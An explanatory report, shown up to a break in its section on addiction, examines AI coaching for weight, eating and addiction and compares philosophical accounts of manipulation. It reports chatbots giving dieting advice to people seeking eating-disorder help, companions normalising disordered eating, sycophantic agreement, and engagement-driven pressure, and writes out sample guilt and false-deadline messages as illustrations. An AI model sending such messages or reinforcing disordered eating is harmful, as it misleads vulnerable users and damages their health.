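# When AI Coaching on Weight, Eating and Addiction Becomes Manipulation

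## AI coaching for weight, eating and addiction

An AI coach is software that uses a language model to help a person change a habit. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies; ChatGPT runs on one. People use AI coaches to lose weight, eat differently, drink less, stop smoking or stop betting. The coach may set targets, keep records, send reminders, praise, warn or argue. In a February 2026 survey, a fifth of US adults said they use chatbots for diet and fitness information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*.

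Some of these people have, or are close to having, a condition that makes coaching on food or habits risky. An eating disorder is a psychiatric illness in which a lasting disturbance of eating damages a person's health or ability to function. People with anorexia nervosa restrict food and intensely fear gaining weight. People with bulimia nervosa have episodes of uncontrolled eating and regularly try to undo them, for instance by purging. Binge-eating disorder involves the same kind of episodes without the regular attempts to undo them. People of any body size can have an eating disorder.

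Disordered eating is a wider term for harmful patterns, such as rigid restriction or occasional purging, that may not be frequent or severe enough for a diagnosis. It can develop into a full eating disorder.

Addiction means continuing to use a substance or pursue an activity despite serious harm, with craving and weakened control. The diagnoses in psychiatric manuals are substance use disorders and, for betting, gambling disorder. Many people who drink heavily or bet often are not addicted. Among those who are, many relapse several times before they stop for good.

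### Apps, chatbots and characters

Dedicated health apps are the most obvious kind of AI coach. Google sells one, Google Health Coach, as part of a monthly subscription (Google, 2026). New users tell the coach about their goals, daily routine and injuries in conversation. It then proposes weekly targets and daily suggestions, which they can change by talking to it. The coach can draw on sleep and exercise data, location, weather and, in the United States, medical records. Users can also photograph a meal for a nutritional analysis. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, distinguish such products from general chatbots because the products hold sustained conversations about health, use what people disclose about themselves, and can shape their health decisions.

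General chatbots now meet much of that description too. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and since July 2026 users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data to it. OpenAI had first tried a separate health area, but among people with access to it, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, often during ordinary tasks like planning meals. A lot of coaching therefore happens in conversations that nobody set up as coaching.

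Companion and role-play characters are even further removed from clinical care. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about such products, distinguishes companion chatbots from task assistants by their purpose, which is to provide emotional support, motivation and personalised social contact. Replika offers each user such a companion. Character.AI lets people chat with characters that they or other users have written, and Consumer Federation of America's *No License Required* (2026) found virtual "therapists" among them. Futurism reported in 2024 that the platform also hosted characters built around eating disorders, a few of which were presented as experts in recovery. Unlike a health company, which has to put its name to its app, a character's creator may be anonymous, and may have no training or have an eating disorder themselves.

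### The techniques

Most of the methods these systems use to change behaviour are older than language models. The Behavior Change Technique Taxonomy, the field's standard catalogue, lists 93 techniques. Coaching apps usually use some of the following.

| Technique | What the coach does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | Agrees a specific target with the user | Two evenings a week without alcohol |
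| Self-monitoring | Has users record their own behaviour | A smoker logs each cigarette and where they smoked it |
| Feedback | Tells the user what the record shows | "You smoked less on the days you walked to work" |
| Reminders | Prompts an action at a useful moment | A message before the weekly shop to take the list |
| Praise | Answers a step forward with approval | "Well done for telling your brother about the betting" |
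| Social comparison | Shows how the user stands next to others | A leaderboard of weekly steps |
| Streaks | Counts unbroken days and starts again after a lapse | "Day 40 without a bet" |
| Commitment devices | Helps users make backsliding harder in advance | A gambler blocks their own access to betting sites for six months |

Companies often call their reminders "nudges", but the word has a narrower meaning in behavioural science. There, a nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or changing incentives much. A food-ordering screen that lists water above soft drinks nudges its users, who can still order a soft drink at the same price. A reminder may work as a nudge, but a fine for missing a target does not, because it changes the incentives.

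Autonomy is a person's capacity to decide and act on their own reasons and values. It does not require acting alone. A gambler who blocks betting sites has fewer options the next day but has arguably exercised autonomy, because the block serves a plan the gambler thought about and still endorses. Autonomy is harder to judge when a person's values are unsettled, or when craving or illness influences what they say they want.

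### What a language model adds

Older coaching programs chose their messages from a fixed library. For example, three days without a weight entry would trigger a template that somebody had written and checked beforehand. A language model writes a new reply each time, so a user can describe the argument that came before a drinking session and get a reply about it. However, no clinician has read that reply before the user sees it.

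ChatGPT can store memories from health conversations unless the user turns the feature off, so a goal someone mentioned in spring can shape a reply in autumn. Memory and connected data also let it tailor its advice. In an example OpenAI published, the chatbot suggests a brisk walk after dinner, taking into account the user's recent activity and a missed workout.

An AI coach is also available at any hour, which matters because urges to drink, bet or binge can come at any time. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 28% said they used chatbots to get health information quickly, 22% because it cost little or nothing, and 18% for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. The last group is important here because shame keeps many people with addictions and eating disorders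 away from human help.

Each of these features also gives a coach more influence. Software that records when a person feels lonely, and which appeals have worked on them, can use this to time and word its messages. Liu and Liu list persuasive conversational design among the factors that may amplify the risks of health chatbots. This is more worrying if a company also tunes its product to increase how much people use it (engagement optimisation).

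### What coaching can achieve

The case for automated coaching starts with how few people receive human coaching. About 97.6 million adults in the United States have prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). People who complete a diet and exercise programme with a human coach are 58% less likely to develop the disease. Yet fewer than 1% of eligible adults take part in one (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, 2026).

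Could software fill the gap? The best evidence so far comes from a randomised trial by Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*. They enrolled 368 adults with prediabetes and overweight or obesity at two US sites, in Baltimore and in Reading, Pennsylvania. Chance decided whether each person got a referral to an automated app called Sweetch, with a connected digital scale, or to a remote programme led by human coaches. Both lasted 12 months. To count as a success, a participant had to keep their long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) below the diabetic range throughout and also reach one of three marks:

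- a weight loss of at least 5%
- a weight loss of at least 4% together with 150 minutes of physical activity a week
- a fall in HbA1c of at least 0.2 percentage points

In the app group, 58 of 183 people succeeded (31.7%), compared with 59 of 185 (31.9%) in the human-led group. The trial tested noninferiority, meaning whether the app was worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 15 percentage points. That margin was generous, because a 15-point shortfall would have meant losing nearly half of the human programme's successes. The app passed with an estimated difference of 0.2 points, but it could still be moderately worse, since the confidence interval extended to a disadvantage of 8.2 points.

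The two groups also had similar results on the separate measures. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, reports that 16.9% of the app group and 20.0% of the human-led group lost at least 5% of their weight, and that 26.9% of each group lowered their blood sugar by the required amount. Of those referred to the app, 93.4% started and 63.9% finished, against 82.7% and 50.3% for human coaching. The trial compared everyone referred to each programme, so the app's higher uptake and completion count towards its result, even if human coaching was more effective for the people who attended. The trial had no group without coaching, so it does not show how much either programme achieved compared with no coaching.

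The trial's larger limitation for this report is that Sweetch did not converse with users. It selected push notifications using reinforcement learning, a method in which software adjusts its choices according to rewards and penalties. The inputs included the user's weight, meal log, location, calendar and phone movements, and the rewards depended on how the user behaved. No language model did the coaching, so Sweetch was not an AI coach in the strict sense.

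It is also unclear how much the adaptive part contributed. Lalani and colleagues surveyed 128 of the app's users at the end of the year. Half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, and 47% agreed that weight tracking had. Only 29% agreed that the notifications had helped, and slightly more disagreed. Respondents were mostly indifferent to leaderboards and competitions. People who opened the app on more than 175 days had about 2.6 times the odds of success of those who opened it on 49 days or fewer, though Lalani and colleagues caution that early success may have kept people coming back, and motivated people may use an app more. Use declined over the year.

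EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* summarises a follow-up in which the human-led programme scored higher than the app in every area of a 30-item acceptability scale, and 46.5% of the app group would have preferred a human coach. The app's lack of conversation may be part of the reason. A language model could provide conversation, but it would also introduce a kind of influence that this trial did not test.

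There is much less evidence for coaches that do use language models. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such systems for cardiometabolic conditions, such as diabetes, obesity, high blood pressure and heart disease. Half of the studies were technical evaluations, many of which used simulated patients or sample questions. Only four were randomised trials, which were generally short and had between 43 and 214 participants. Three of the 38 studies reported objective measures of health, and one of those had a single participant. Zhao and colleagues conclude that effects beyond a few weeks remain largely unexplored.

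Most of the systems in the review did little coaching. Thirty gave instructions on how to do something and 27 explained health consequences, but only three included any goal setting or planning. In systems with self-monitoring, fixed rules ran it, and the language model supplied explanation and sympathy. Fifteen of the studies described no safety mechanism, and almost none systematically tracked harm. The review covers work published up to November 2025, much of it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the products of 2026 are more capable than the systems in it. They may coach better, but these studies don't show their long-term effects.

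### One technique, different users

All of this evidence concerns people who have a sensible medical reason to lose weight or lower their blood sugar. The diabetes trial excluded anyone with psychiatric barriers to taking part, but nobody screens users outside a trial.

Consider a food diary with a word of praise for each day within target. Someone with prediabetes may learn from it when they snack and decide to change that. Someone with anorexia nervosa may treat the target as a ceiling to stay further and further below, and the praise then rewards the illness. *Safer for Whom?*, a 2026 study of chatbot safety in conversations about eating disorders, makes the general point: guidance on diet, exercise or weight (*Safer for Whom?*, 2026)

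 that looks harmless can reinforce the vulnerabilities behind the disorder. The best-known case is Tessa, a support chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave dieting advice to people seeking help, as Psychiatric Times (2025) recounts.

Warm replies can also do harm. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), simulated users, some with eating disorders, talked to Replika. Its replies mostly expressed curiosity and care, but they frequently mirrored or normalised disordered eating. In addiction coaching, a streak may keep one former gambler from betting because they want to protect a count of 40 days, but another who is back at zero after a single bet may decide that the effort is wasted and keep betting.

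The same reminder, praise or warning can help one user and mislead or harm another, so the technique alone does not separate the good cases from the bad ones. The difference might lie in how the influence works, particularly whether it bypasses the person's judgement, which is roughly what manipulation means. It might also lie in the person's condition, what they agreed to, or how things turn out for them. These criteria can conflict, since pressure sometimes improves a person's health and honest advice sometimes damages it.

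## How manipulation differs from persuasion and nudging

Manipulation can misdirect a person's judgement as well as bypass it. It is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, which offers true information and reasons that the person can weigh and reject. A coach who explains how alcohol disturbs sleep is persuading, while one who invents a study about it is manipulating. Most coaching falls between these two, and philosophers disagree about how much of it is manipulation.

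Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. If a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner starts to waver, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her going back, many people would still think the friend did right. So calling a coach's message manipulative does not settle whether anyone should send it.

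### Coercion, deception and nudges

Coercion changes a person's options, whereas manipulation, according to the philosopher Joseph Raz, leaves them alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". An employer coerces its staff if it threatens to dismiss anyone who stops using its weight-loss app. The staff understand their situation, and they comply to avoid losing their jobs.

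Some pressure is too weak to be coercion. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. He hasn't been convinced, but he could still refuse, and they class such cases as manipulation. A coach that tells users how disappointed it will be puts the same sort of pressure on them.

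Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a special case of manipulation, as many philosophers do. But people can also manipulate with true statements. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) imagines a couple, Jack and Jill, discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer will lay people off. Jack brings this up because an anxious Jill will be easier to bully into seeing his family. The threat to her job is real, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. An AI coach that remembers a user's divorce could bring it up in the same way to get them to log meals again.

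Nudges, which steer choice through the way options are presented, are harder to classify. Some only make information clearer, while others rely on quick, automatic reactions. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of people survive it than when told that 10% die. Does a surgeon who deliberately picks the first wording manipulate the patient? Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to use some wording, just as a cafeteria has to put something at eye level.

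The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the fact that every menu steers people somewhere doesn't justify every way of steering them. It gives the example of a passenger on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people on his way to a job interview, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

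### The rival definitions

Noggle's 1996 account compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to induce a faulty mental state by moving one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

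This account covers a wide range of cases, including lies, insinuation, temptation and sulking. It also explains why the same method can be treatment in one setting and manipulation in another. Conditioning is therapy when a psychologist uses it to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own view of what to do, but it is manipulation when a betting company uses it to build a desire its customers would rather not have.

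Noggle defines the ideal by the influencer's own view. He compares manipulation to lying, since someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying. On this account, an AI coach's designer who sincerely believes that heavy people ought to be ashamed of themselves could shame users all day without manipulating any of them. Noggle accepts this kind of result, and adds that such conduct may be wrong on other grounds. Werner (2024) objects that the validity of the influencer's beliefs about the other person's ideal state must matter, even in an account centred on the influencer. Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard, under which the induced state has to be faulty in fact. The designer's shaming would then count as manipulation, but someone would have to say which feelings about weight are correct.

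Noggle's newer version, the Mistake Account, defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes, according to the publisher's description of his 2025 book, *Manipulation*. Noggle aims to cover both trickery and pressure with one definition. Nagging and emotional blackmail need not involve a false belief, but he argues that they work by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is another kind of mistake.

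Coaching produces an awkward case for the view that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. Someone who thinks they shouldn't bet tonight, and who closes the betting site only to stop an app from nagging, has done what they judged best, so it is hard to identify a mistake. Massimo Renzo's account handles the case better because it also covers getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

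By contrast, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat secrecy as essential. They define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition fits much of what worries people about apps. For example, a gambler who gets a free bet at eleven at night sees the offer but not the software's prediction that he would be lonely then, so he can't take that into account when deciding whether to bet. Sax (2021), in *Optimization of What?*, largely follows this account in arguing that health apps tuned for engagement risk manipulating their users.

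The philosopher Moti Gorin uses an example from addiction to counter the view that manipulation must be hidden. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of being drunk, and he makes no secret of his aim. After a stressful event she gives in, her work suffers, and he gets the job. It seems clear that he manipulated her by exploiting a weakness, even though he hid nothing.

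In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) calls an action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. By this definition, manipulation comes in degrees and can include influences that people notice. The definition also connects to two familiar complaints about manipulation, that it fails to respect people's autonomy and that it may lead them to serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own.

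The definition may be too broad. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may tell a smoker nothing new and prompt no reflection, but it isn't obviously manipulative. Whether the definition covers it depends on the word "sufficiently", and people who disagree about the picture will disagree about how much reflection is sufficient. Sunstein's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, uses narrower language. *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, his summary of the book, describes manipulation as trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation.

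*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the chosen method reveals to that person any reasons they may have for doing so. The definition suits products that companies adjust by trial and error. Klenk's example is the reminders in the meditation app Headspace, which are manipulative if the designers wanted more use of the app no matter what, but not if they chose the reminders to show users that there is reason to meditate.

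One objection is that this kind of carelessness is very common. Parents coax small children into brushing their teeth without trying to show them why, and most sellers don't aim to reveal a buyer's reasons. Klenk accepts that all this is manipulation and denies that manipulation is always bad. His position is consistent, but it makes the charge of manipulation much less informative, because a critic who shows that a coaching app manipulates its users in Klenk's sense still has to show that the manipulation is wrong.

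Medical ethics has usually treated rational persuasion as always acceptable, coercion as almost never acceptable, and everything between them as manipulation. In *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012), the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby replaces the label "manipulation" with "nonargumentative influence", which she divides into influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it. She argues that either kind can be permissible in health care, depending on the influencer's motives and on the context, including whether the influence threatens or promotes the patient's autonomy.

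Her approach works well for the picture of the lungs, which a clinic can use to help smokers do what they already want to do. It works less well for a fake health scare that gets someone off cigarettes for good. The person may end up with more control over their life, but most people would still object to the lie. A clinic can ask how the scare affects the person's autonomy, but it still won't know how much the lie should count.

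### When fear and guilt fit the facts

None of these accounts implies that every appeal to emotion is manipulative. Noggle gives the example of a person who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. Sadness is an appropriate response here. On his account, an emotional appeal is manipulative when the influencer tries to produce an emotion that they think doesn't fit.

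An emotion can fail to fit in several ways. The belief behind it may be false, as when a coach frightens a user with an invented test result. The emotion may also be wrong for the facts. Some guilt is appropriate when someone has let their family down by gambling away the rent, but eating a slice of birthday cake wrongs nobody, so a coach that tries to make a user feel guilty about it is misleading them even if everything it says about the cake is true. Finally, the emotion may give a fact more weight than it deserves. A man who drinks heavily has good reason to fear liver disease, but a coach that mentions his liver whenever he thinks about cancelling his subscription is using that fear to keep him as a customer.

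Noggle specifies that a manipulator tries to make a person fall further short of the ideal than they already do. This matters for people with anorexia nervosa, whose fear of gaining weight is already far out of proportion. A warning that might give someone else a reasonable amount of concern would make their fear even more disproportionate. If the sender knows that and sends it anyway, the warning is manipulative on Noggle's account.

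A coaching message can fit the facts and still be cruel or pushy. Reasonable people can also disagree about what fits, such as whether a lapse calls for shame, regret or little concern, and Noggle concedes that there may be no objective standard to settle such disagreements.

### One evening message in five versions

Martin is 52, has prediabetes and has never had an eating disorder. He uses a weight-loss coach and planned to cook a vegetable curry tonight. At eight o'clock, tired from work, he tells the coach that he is going to order a pizza and forget about the plan. The coach could send any of these replies:

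- Plain fact: "The curry takes 20 minutes and you have everything for it. One pizza won't undo your progress, though."
- His own reason: "You told me you started this because you didn't want to get diabetes like your father. Does that matter to you tonight?"
- Social comparison: "Most people who joined when you did stuck to their plan today."
- Guilt: "Your daughter believes in you. If you order that pizza, you're letting her down."
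- False urgency: "Get back on your plan in the next ten minutes or you'll lose everything you've gained this month."

In this example, a product team wrote all five and knows the following facts. One pizza will make no noticeable difference to Martin's health. The statement about other users is true. His daughter knows he is trying to lose weight and wouldn't mind about the pizza. There is no deadline. The example includes a team because Noggle and Klenk both judge an influence by what the influencer intends or cares about, and philosophers dispute whether software without intentions can manipulate anyone.

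The table applies each account to each message. For the first four accounts, the entries show whether the message counts as manipulation. The last column gives the type of influence in Blumenthal-Barby's scheme, which doesn't use the word "manipulation".

| Message | Faulty mental state (Noggle, 1996) | Hidden influence (Susser and others) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Careless influence (Klenk) | Type of influence (Blumenthal-Barby) |
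|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | No | No | No | Only if the team didn't care whether it informed him | Argument |
| His own reason | No | No | No | Only if the team didn't care whether it reminded him of a reason | Mostly argument |
| Social comparison | Yes, if the team thinks other users' dinners are irrelevant to him | Perhaps, if he couldn't easily notice the pull to conform | Partly | Yes, if the team chose it only because it works | Mostly bypasses reason |
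| Guilt | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Counters reason |
| False urgency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Counters reason, with a lie |

The false deadline is manipulation under all the definitions. It gives Martin a false belief, hides that the deadline is made up, and leaves him no time to think. The team can't believe that the deadline reveals a reason, because they know there isn't one.

The definitions disagree most clearly about the guilt message. The team knows that Martin's daughter wouldn't mind, so it is trying to make him feel unwarranted guilt. But Martin can see exactly what the message is for, and he may be annoyed and order the pizza anyway. If manipulation has to be covert, the message isn't manipulation, though it is still bad behaviour.

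The comparison with other users is harder to judge. It could give Martin a reason to think the plan is probably realistic, if most people managed to cook after a day's work. It could also work simply by making him feel left behind. Because the words are the same in both cases, the judgment depends on the team's purpose and Martin's reaction. Under Sunstein's definition, the message falls in between, because it offers a fact to think about and also relies on a reaction that needs no thought.

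Under Klenk's definition, surprisingly, the team could be acting manipulatively even when it sends Martin the plain fact, which is true, relevant and balanced. This would be the case if the team chose the message because it brought the most people back to the app out of forty tested, and would have sent a lie just as readily. The definition covers acting manipulatively, which is different from Martin being manipulated. That distinction makes sense, but it means that nobody can tell from the text of a message whether the sender acted manipulatively.

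Reminding Martin of his own reason for losing weight looks the safest of the five, but small changes would make it less safe. If his father went into hospital this morning and the team times the reminder to reach Martin while he is worried, the team is using fear to make one dinner seem far more important than it is. If Martin's reason has changed since last spring, the coach is holding him to one he no longer has.

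### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Suppose the coach announces, "I'm going to make you feel guilty now, because guilt works on you," and then sends the message about Martin's daughter. Most people would still call this manipulative, and some would think the announcement made it worse.

Anne Barnhill gives a well-known example of the same point that doesn't involve software. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels, even though she can clearly see what he is doing.

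One reply is that something must still be hidden, perhaps how the guilt works or what the influencer really wants. That is sometimes true, but a teenager who nags for a phone obviously wants a phone. Klenk considers another reply, that failed attempts to hide something should count too, and points out that Susser and colleagues reject it. It wouldn't help with Mike anyway, because he doesn't try to hide anything.

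Klenk also has an argument against requiring manipulation to be hidden that doesn't depend on intuitions about examples. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's vanity doesn't manipulate her if she happens to notice, even though he does the same thing either way. The definition also seems to put part of the burden on the victim to notice, and it encourages teaching people to spot tricks instead of stopping those who play them. It would suggest that a coaching company could fix a manipulative message by labeling it "this message uses guilt." Such a label might help some users resist, but the facts still wouldn't justify the guilt.

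Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, though hiding an influence often makes it harder to resist. And some hidden influence isn't manipulative, such as Klenk's example of a nurse assisting at an operation, whose influence on the patient goes unnoticed.

Mike's case is a problem for other definitions too. In Barnhill's story, he thinks that Janice *ought* to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. Since he isn't trying to move her away from what he considers the right emotion, Noggle's 1996 account implies that he isn't manipulating her. Klenk says that Mike counts as careless about reasons, but this can be questioned, because Mike may well think that his fear is a reason for her to stay at home and that he is helping her to see it. The example shows that manipulation can be open, but it doesn't clearly support any of the alternative definitions.

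### Is bypassing deliberation enough?

Now suppose Martin does order in, through a screen that his coach provides. The coach has preselected the smaller portion, but the larger one is next to it at its usual price, and he can choose it with one tap. Many people will keep the default without thinking about it, so the preselection influences Martin while largely bypassing his deliberation. Still, it would be strange to class it with the false deadline.

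On Noggle's account the default isn't manipulation, provided the team thinks that a smaller portion is what Martin has most reason to order. Blumenthal-Barby's scheme classifies it as an influence that bypasses reason and is probably permissible. On Klenk's account it probably is manipulation, because Klenk explicitly includes designers who steer people for their own good without trying to give them insight. Under Sunstein's 2016 definition, the answer depends on how much reflection a pizza order deserves. Under his later wording the default isn't manipulation, since a visible option that anyone can change is hardly trickery.

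The default is mild because Martin can see it and easily reverse it, little depends on it, and it serves a goal he set himself. It would look less innocent without these features, for example if the team hid the larger portion three screens deep, or preselected it because the restaurant pays a commission. Both versions bypass deliberation about as much as the original does, so bypassing deliberation can't be what makes them worse.

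Bypassing a person's reasoning entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising would, isn't necessary for manipulation either. Guilt trips, nagging and false deadlines all give people something to reason about. The false deadline works only because Martin draws a sensible conclusion from a false premise. Renzo thinks manipulators typically use people's ability to act on reasons to make them do so badly.

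A working definition of manipulation by AI needs to cover more than bypassing a person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues, who tested a Google model, define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They treat nudging as a separate category because it changes how options are presented. But the two can overlap. A designer who sets a default because people won't think about it both changes how options are presented and exploits a bias.

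### Common ground and open cases

All four definitions start from a contrast between manipulation and giving someone reasons they can assess. Under all four, the false deadline is manipulation, but the plain fact and the reminder of Martin's own reason are not when the sender means to inform him. A coach that never lied, never invented pressure and chose its messages for what they help users understand would not be manipulative under nearly all of these definitions.

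The definitions differ in what makes influence manipulative. Noggle's 1996 account and Klenk's focus on the influencer, the hidden-influence account on what the target could notice, and Sunstein's on how the decision came about. Applying them to an AI coach therefore requires different evidence. A company's records of how it chose its messages could show carelessness, and interviews with users could show whether they noticed the influence, but neither source could show both.

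Some philosophers doubt that any single definition of manipulation will work. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, with no one essential feature and cases that resemble clear examples to varying degrees. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced a debate between Cohen and Noggle for September 2026, with commentaries by four more authors due in March 2027. Barnhill suggests that applied ethics can often proceed without settling what manipulation is, by picking out the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

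That advice is useful for the cases still in dispute. The complaint about the open guilt trip is that the guilt is excessive, whether or not anyone hides it. The complaint about the designer who sincerely believes in shame is that the belief is false and harms users. When a team chooses a true statistic only for its persuasive effect, the complaint is about the team's indifference. When nagging keeps a gambler from betting, the complaint is about pressure, even though the gambler agrees with the goal. The smaller portion may not deserve any complaint, at least for a user like Martin.

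## What makes a user vulnerable

Martin can take the preselected smaller portion and think no more about it. For a woman with anorexia nervosa, the same screen may confirm her belief that she mustn't have the larger one. She is a vulnerable user, meaning something about her condition or situation makes an ordinary influence more likely to mislead or harm her.

In *Interrogating the concept of vulnerability in social research ethics*, Traianou and Hammersley (2024) point out that "vulnerable" can mean either that people can't give informed consent or that they face a raised risk of harm. Many people with an eating disorder or an addiction are vulnerable only in the second sense. They understand what a coaching app does and can decide whether to install it, but a message that Martin would shrug off can ruin their evening.

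### Groups, layers and systems

Codes of research ethics have mostly treated vulnerability as a fixed trait of certain groups. According to *Ethics in Practice and Ethnography*, documents like the Belmont Report and the Declaration of Helsinki apply the term to people who deserve special protection because of a characteristic they share. A coaching company could do the same by asking new users about diagnoses and giving a restricted product to anyone who reports one. This simple rule would restrict a man who recovered from bulimia 15 years ago and wants to stop smoking, and it would miss vulnerable users who have no diagnosis.

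The bioethicist Florencia Luna thinks of vulnerability in layers. In her example, which *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells, a woman becomes vulnerable if she lives in a country that limits reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and can't read. Being a woman doesn't make her vulnerable by itself. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* describes each layer as a disposition that raises the risk of harm in a particular context, and calls whatever turns that risk into harm a "trigger". Some layers also cascade, making others worse.

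A man with a gambling disorder might be in debt and living alone after a divorce. Payday is a trigger for his gambling. His debts also make him vulnerable in other ways, because he is ashamed of them and avoids the friends who might notice that he is betting again. A coach can't remove the disorder, but it can avoid sending him messages about money on payday. Luna's approach encourages this kind of partial remedy, whereas labeling him vulnerable only identifies him as a member of an at-risk group.

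Help can itself make a person vulnerable in a new way. Catriona Mackenzie and colleagues call this "pathogenic" vulnerability, according to *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education*. An example would be a food diary that starts a healthy teenager on rigid dieting.

In their work on digital vulnerability, Natali Helberger and colleagues take a third view, that digital systems can find or create weakness in anyone because companies collect data about people and keep adjusting what those people see. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) cites interviews that show how this can happen. People with a history of disordered eating described weight-loss advertisements that seemed to follow them around the internet, drawing on their past searches and clicks. For some, repeated exposure revived old fixations after they had made progress.

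This third view makes it harder for a company to claim that it played no part in a user's weakness. But if everyone is vulnerable, the word no longer helps a coach decide whom to treat differently. Luna's layers are more useful here because a diagnosis can be one layer and the coach's design another.

### How eating disorders change the effect of a message

A symptom is ego-syntonic when people experience it as part of who they are or want to be. Restriction in anorexia is often ego-syntonic. In an example from *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia*, an extreme diet fits a patient's wish to push herself towards perfection, even though it harms her relationships or career. Reminding her of her own reason for losing weight, the message that looked safest in Martin's case, may not be safe for her, because that reason may come from the illness. People usually hate their binges, by contrast, but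 someone desperate to stop may welcome a strict diet that sets off the next one.

Rigid thinking changes how people interpret plain information. Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates. One said that people with anorexia may treat a description of a "normal" diet as a set of rules. Another, the psychologist Cheri Levinson, said that black-and-white thinking makes it hard for people with eating disorders to question advice that sounds authoritative. The right advice can also be the opposite of the usual advice. The psychologist Brittany Matheson pointed out that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia.

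*Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* notes that weight and shape have a disproportionate influence on self-respect in anorexia. Praise for losing weight can therefore feel like a judgement of the whole person. Reaching a target weight may not bring relief, because patients often lower the target as they lose weight. Comparison with other patients is also risky. Clinicians told Winecoff and Klyman that they sometimes avoid group therapy, particularly with adolescents, because patients may compete over who is the sickest.

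Many people with eating disorders conceal their symptoms, partly out of shame and partly because they want to keep the disorder. Others don't think they have anything to disclose. In *Your mind doesn’t have room for anything else*, a study of people with current or past anorexia, one participant who was still ill thought the illness hadn't really affected her, and another saw no problem in the mirror, although her father could see one. A coach that relies on users to report an eating disorder will therefore miss some people who answer honestly.

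Finally, many patients are ambivalent about recovery. "I did want a way out but I also didn't," one says in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010). A chatbot that tends to agree with its users (sycophancy) may strengthen whichever side they express at the time. Clinicians try not to do this. The researcher Savannah Erwin told Winecoff and Klyman that if a patient asks why she needs so much food, clinicians may avoid debating the amount and ask what nourishing herself means to her.

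### How addiction changes it

Craving is a strong desire for a drink, drug or bet that can crowd out everything else for a while. Often a cue sets it off, such as a place, time of day or person associated with drinking, drug use or betting. Because of this response, called cue reactivity, even a supportive message can backfire. "Day 40 without a bet!" may remind a former gambler of betting on a day when he had forgotten about it.

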